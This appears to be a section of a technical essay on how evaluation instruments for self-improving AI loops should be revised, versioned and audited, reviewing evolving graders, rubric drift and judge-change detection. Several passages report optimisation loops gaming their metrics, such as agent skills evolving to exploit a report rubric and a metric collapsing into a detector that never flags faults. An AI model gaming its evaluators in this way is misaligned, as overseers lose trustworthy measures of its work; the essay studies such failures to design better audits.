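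None of these experiments isolates the effect of reusing a gate. To measure it, someone could run a loop and pause after the gate's 5th, 20th and 100th use. At each pause, they would score the current version on the gate's cases and on a large set that the loop never used. Repeating this over many runs would show how much reuse inflates the score, because chance differences between the two sets would average out.

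## When should the instrument change, and who may change it?

The instrument will have to change sooner or later. Someone will have to replace a held-out set that the loop has used too often, correct a wrong reference answer, or switch judges because a provider has withdrawn the old one. People need a way to make these changes without mistaking the resulting shift in scores for an improvement in the system.

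### Why instruments go out of date

People often cannot state all their criteria before they see a system's outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks, either as code or as prompts for a judge. The user grades a sample of outputs, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those grades. In a user study, the researchers observed what they call criteria drift, in which users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading the outputs helped them work out their criteria.

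Some of this drift may end once people have graded enough examples, which is a reason to grade some before freezing the criteria. The annotators in Cemri and colleagues' study did this, refining their definitions between rounds. But some criteria in the EvalGen study seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, and an improvement loop keeps producing new kinds of output. After the loop rewrote its instructions, Nakajima's assistant attempted date arithmetic on a question about which bike someone had serviced, and few people would think to forbid that before seeing it.

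Criteria that people form while reading one system's outputs may also favour that system. After reading a hundred confident answers, a reviewer might start to expect confidence and mark down a correctly hedged answer from an older version. Graders therefore have to try new criteria on the old outputs too, preferably without knowing which version wrote each answer.

Failures change as the system improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) studies a loop that improves an agent's harness and, in each round, selects the rubric criteria that most need attention. The paper compares two rounds by Jaccard similarity, the number of criteria selected in both rounds divided by the number selected in either. If two rounds each select ten criteria and share four, the similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. In both settings studied, similarity to the first round fell sharply at the start and stayed low, while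 the differences between consecutive rounds became smaller.

The paper takes this as support for a rubric that evolves. But a long, fixed list of criteria could produce the same pattern, because a loop that repairs one weakness then moves on to another, which may have been on the list from the start. To find out whether the list was inadequate, someone would have to count the failures that fitted none of the original criteria.

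Those failures are a problem for a fixed rubric. According to *DecoEvo*, once a system does well on what the rubric measures, the optimiser gets no information about what the rubric omits. The paper also warns that if the loop keeps any rubric change that raises the current system's score, the rubric may only become easier to satisfy.

Instruments also contain mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the update, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused the benchmark to reject a correct answer, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. Not every error need have had that effect, but an optimiser working against the old version could have raised the system's score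 by fitting it to the benchmark's mistakes. The hardest tier also went from 50 problems to 43, so percentages on the two versions cover different sets of problems.

METR made a correction of this kind to its time-horizon estimates in March 2026. The fix, which METR discusses in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, although the models had not changed. Someone who compared an uncorrected figure for an older model with a corrected figure for a newer one could miss a real improvement of 25%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

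### Metrics that evolve with the system

Some researchers let the loop revise its own metric as it runs. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for this, starting from the observation that many applications have no reliable metric to hold fixed.

Their loop builds a metric from small detectors, each of which checks an output for a particular drawback. It tries combinations of detectors and favours those that agree with ten trusted reference items, or anchors. It also uses the consensus over unlabelled outputs, which discourages a metric that fits only the ten anchors. Another anchor, which the loop never reads, serves as an audit.

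Zhang and colleagues ran this loop together with another that improves an agent's skills. They call the combination Double Ratchet and tested it on writing code, turning questions into queries for company databases, and writing reports that have no reference answer. For comparison, they ran the same skill loop using the ground truth as the metric or, where there was none, the best available rubric. With the evolved metric, the held-out gain was 88–110% of the gain in that comparison.

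That is a good result for a metric trained on so few trusted items. (A figure above 100% doesn't mean that the evolved metric was more accurate than the ground truth, since both gains vary by chance and one of the comparisons may have been with an imperfect rubric.)

Ten anchors would be weak protection on their own. If each is a yes-or-no label, a metric that assigns labels at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a search through 1,000 independent random metrics would find a perfect match about 62% of the time. Even for a metric chosen in advance, matching all ten gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on its error rate for new items. An audit on items the search has not used is therefore essential.

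When the researchers removed the guards that depend on the anchors, the metric collapsed into an empty detector, one that never reports a fault. Such detectors always agree with one another, so consensus alone cannot rule them out. Removing the rules for adding and retiring detectors did not cause this collapse.

Despite the anchors, the skills evolved to exploit the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding or changing a single detector fixed it. A task-aware judge then preferred the evolved reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs for which it had a preference. If half of all pairs were ties, for example, the evolved report would have been judged better in about 38% of all pairs and worse in about 12%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should expect such failures and put audits outside the loop.

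Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, revise a solver, which does the task, and a grader, which scores and criticises the result. The loop changes the grader's prompt in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds, so that a change in the results is easier to attribute to one of them. Neither revision uses reference answers. The most useful comparison in the paper is with the same method when the grader is the benchmark's own evaluator and never changes:

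| Benchmark | Starting solver | Trained with an evolving grader | Trained with the fixed reference evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 92.8 | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 96.0 ± 0.2 |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 89.4 ± 2.5 | 86.1 ± 2.7 |
| Professional spreadsheets | 47.6 | 52.2 ± 1.8 | 54.9 ± 2.4 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 84.7 ± 0.4 | 84.7 ± 1.0 |

The figures are percentages with standard deviations over three runs. With so few runs, none of the differences between the last two columns is clear. The evolving grader did about as well as the trusted evaluator, which is useful to anyone who doesn't have one, but the table gives little reason to replace a trusted evaluator that already exists.

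An evolving grader can also get worse while the solver improves, so someone has to test the grader separately. DUET normally returns to tasks whose scores have recently changed. When Gao and colleagues made it take tasks in a fixed rotation on the financial benchmark, the grader's agreement with the reference evaluator on paired answers fell from 67.9% to 62.7%, while the solver improved from 92.8% to 95.9%.

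In *Verify by Doing* (2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues study an agent that gets no outside feedback on whether it has finished a task. An evaluator inspects the agent's work with tools, and the loop revises both the agent's procedures and the evaluator's. In one example, the agent had to prepare a budget workbook. The first evaluator looked only at labels and headings, while a later version read the expense and revenue cells to check the totals.

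| Tasks | Starting model | Evaluator's procedures fixed | Evaluator's procedures evolve | Search with the benchmark's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workflows | 22.3 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 42.6 |
| Banking service | 35.1 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 56.4 |
| Professional documents | 70.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 83.6 |

Letting the evaluator evolve added 1.6, 2.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so each gain is small compared with the noise, though all three are positive. Most of the improvement over the starting model came without any change to the evaluator's procedures.

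The results in the last column came from a different search method. That method reached 31.8%, 41.2% and 78.0% without the benchmark's scores, so access to them added between 5.6 and 15.2 points, several times as much as letting the evaluator evolve. This exaggerates what a user would gain, because the benchmark's scores were also used to choose the final answers that the benchmark then graded. Still, a team that can obtain trusted labels should probably get them before building an evaluator that rewrites itself.

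In another test, Lin and colleagues isolated the evaluator's effect more directly. They gave the initial and evolved evaluators the same six finished outputs for each workflow task and had each evaluator choose one. The evolved evaluators' choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often. Since both sets of evaluators chose from the same outputs, the difference came from better evaluation.

Each of these systems keeps part of the instrument fixed:

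| System | What the loop may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Double Ratchet, by Zhang and colleagues | the combination of detectors | the reference items, including the held-out anchor |
| DUET, by Gao and colleagues | the grader's prompt | the models, tools and working environments, and a labelled validation set |
| Verify by Doing, by Lin and colleagues | the evaluator's instructions, working rubrics and skills | the task requirements, the permissions, and the rules for choosing outputs and accepting changes |

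DUET depends least on its fixed labels. It uses them to choose the best version of each agent and to decide when to stop, but Gao and colleagues report similar results from running a set number of rounds without them. In Verify by Doing, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if a reviewer with fixed instructions prefers its findings on the same outputs, regardless of which evaluator's findings are presented first. The reviewer is also a language model and can miss the same errors as the evaluator. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and helped select a failed output.

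Verify by Doing leaves the requirements alone and changes only how the evaluator checks them. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further by training a model to write the criteria and their weights, which a frozen verifier then applies. The loop rewards criteria that only some of the system's current answers meet, because a criterion that every answer meets cannot guide further improvement. But an irrelevant criterion such as "longer than 200 words" would also divide the answers, so the method needs a second signal about which differences matter. Freezing the verifier does not provide that signal, since the verifier would apply the length criterion as consistently as a good one.

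### A procedure for revising the instrument

These systems suggest that who may approve a change to a detector depends on what it changes. A program can accept or reject a new way of finding an agreed kind of failure by testing it against trusted labels. But the people responsible for the system have to decide whether to change what counts as a failure, because that depends on what people want, and the existing labels follow the old definition.

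In both cases, the optimiser may propose a revision but should not approve it. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates these roles when revising rubrics for judging how agents follow written work procedures. One model reads part of the recorded runs and proposes a small change, such as requiring evidence that the agent really ran a script. It has no access to the other runs and cannot accept its own proposal or delete a critical step. A gate then tests the proposal on the withheld runs. The final rubrics covered 83.7% of the key points in human reference labels, up from 71.6%.

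Each revision also needs a written reason that would still hold if the revision had moved the score in the opposite direction. "The reference answer is wrong" is such a reason, but "the new rule better reflects our progress" is not. Reviewers should check the answers marked right as carefully as those marked wrong. Suppose an assistant is marked right on 74 of 100 questions, and reviewers read only the 26 failures. They find four in which the reference was wrong and the assistant was right, so the score rises to 78. If they had also read the 74 successes, they might have found three in which the assistant matched a wrong reference, and the score would be 75.

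The revised instrument has to pass the same validation checks as the first, on outputs from both the old and new systems. A detector tested only on old outputs may miss the failures that prompted the revision.

Every score should be recorded with the version number of the instrument that produced it. The version should cover the taxonomy, detector code, thresholds, judge, judge's prompt, test data and acceptance rule, since a change to any of these can change a verdict. A new version should take effect between runs. If someone finds a serious fault during a run, such as the missing tax labels that led Wahi's optimiser to delete useful rules, stopping and restarting the run is safer than comparing a candidate with a predecessor scored by a different version.

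Finally, the old and new systems both have to be scored on both versions of the instrument.

### Four scores

Suppose the owner of a question-answering assistant suspects that the judge scores confident answers too highly, and replaces it with a stricter one. The assistant has also changed. The scores under version 1 come from Nakajima's run in which the number of right answers rose from 74 to 82, and the scores under version 2 are invented.

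| | Instrument version 1 | Instrument version 2 | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 74 | 70 | −4 |
| New assistant | 82 | 75 | −7 |
| Gain from the new assistant | +8 | +5 | −3 |

Comparing the old assistant's score on the old instrument with the new assistant's score on the new instrument would suggest a gain of only one point, from 74 to 75. Either version of the instrument shows a larger gain when used to score both assistants. If the new judge had been more lenient than the old one, the same comparison would have exaggerated the progress.

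Only three of these scores are needed to decompose an apparent gain. The fourth shows whether the revision affected the two assistants differently. Here the new assistant lost three more points than the old one, so three of its eight points of improvement depended on the old judge. It may have learned a style that the old judge scored highly, or the new judge may score that style too low. People can find out by reading the answers on which the judges disagree, which are usually few enough to read them all.

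If they conclude that version 2 is the better instrument, they should publish a rise from 70 to 75. If one version shows an improvement and the other a decline, nobody should claim progress until people have worked out which version scores the disputed answers correctly.

This comparison takes little work when only the judge has changed, because both judges can score stored answers. When the questions change, both assistants have to answer the new ones. If the old judge disappears before it can score the new assistant, the owner can't obtain the 82 but can still report the gain of five points under version 2. If the old assistant's answers are also lost and it can no longer run, only 74 and 75 remain, and nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. It is therefore worth storing a system's answers along with its scores, and scoring both systems with the old judge before the provider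 retires it.

### When someone else changes the judge

The owner may not know that the judge has a new version. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a product whose score has fallen, where either the product or the judge that scores it could have changed. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items. The current judge then scores one of these items at regular intervals, and a statistical test tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. A change in the product cannot affect these items, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed.

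Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When a stricter scoring prompt disturbed the main score, the method identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second set of data. By contrast, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, so Li uses a test whose overall false-alarm rate stays limited however often people check the results.

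If the alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, the method attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a real decline that happens at the same time. The anchors also cannot reliably convert between old and new scores. In the example above, the stricter judge lowered one assistant's score by four points and the other's by seven, and anchors that resembled the old assistant's answers would have suggested a four-point drop for both. So once the anchors reveal a change, the stored answers still need to be scored with the new judge.

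### Adding a category to Nakajima's taxonomy

Nakajima's loop may not rewrite its taxonomy, but new categories can be registered after validation. The two answers that became wrong in the run with 82 right answers, about the Converse shoes and the bike, suggest a candidate category. In both cases the assistant had the evidence but applied the wrong operation to it, such as looking for the latest value instead of counting. The present taxonomy would put such failures in assemble-internal, along with every other mistake the reader makes with evidence it has received.

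A separate "wrong operation" category would be useful if it led to a different repair, such as the code that Nakajima proposes for checking what a question requires. If the loop could still only edit the reader's instructions, the category would give the author model more detail but would not change where it may edit. So registering the category also means adding it to the table that links categories to permitted edits. After the trouble with the outdated flag, Nakajima made that table alone determine which failures the loop can address.

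The detector would be harder to build than the existing ones, which compare the locations of the evidence with what the reader received and so can't distinguish a wrong count from a wrong date. This one would have to interpret the question and the answer, which probably requires a language model. It might then label the same failure differently on different days. If the detector were also given the reference answer, an error in that answer could make both the diagnosis and the score wrong.

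People could test the detector on the 44 reader failures from the working questions of the five main runs. If only five of those were wrong operations and the detector found all five, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence, so they would need planted examples too. They would also need harmless cases, such as a knowledge-update question for which the latest value is the right answer.

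Accuracy would remain comparable before and after the new category is added, because the judge does not use the taxonomy, but failure counts would not. If the loop begins with nine reader failures and three of them move into a category added mid-run, the number of reader failures falls to six without any repair. A useless candidate could then pass the test that requires its target category to shrink. The loop therefore has to recount the starting failures under the new taxonomy before it tests any candidate.

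The new category could also change what the loop works on first. In the run with 13 reader failures and seven budget-truncation failures, moving six of the 13 to the new category would leave seven reader failures, tied with budget-truncation. The loop might then start by editing the search, although the failures themselves had not changed.

When a new category only subdivides an old one, adding the counts for the two parts gives the old count, and a chart of failures over time can continue under the old heading. This doesn't work when a new category takes failures from several old ones, so someone has to apply both versions of the taxonomy to the stored runs and publish both sets of counts.
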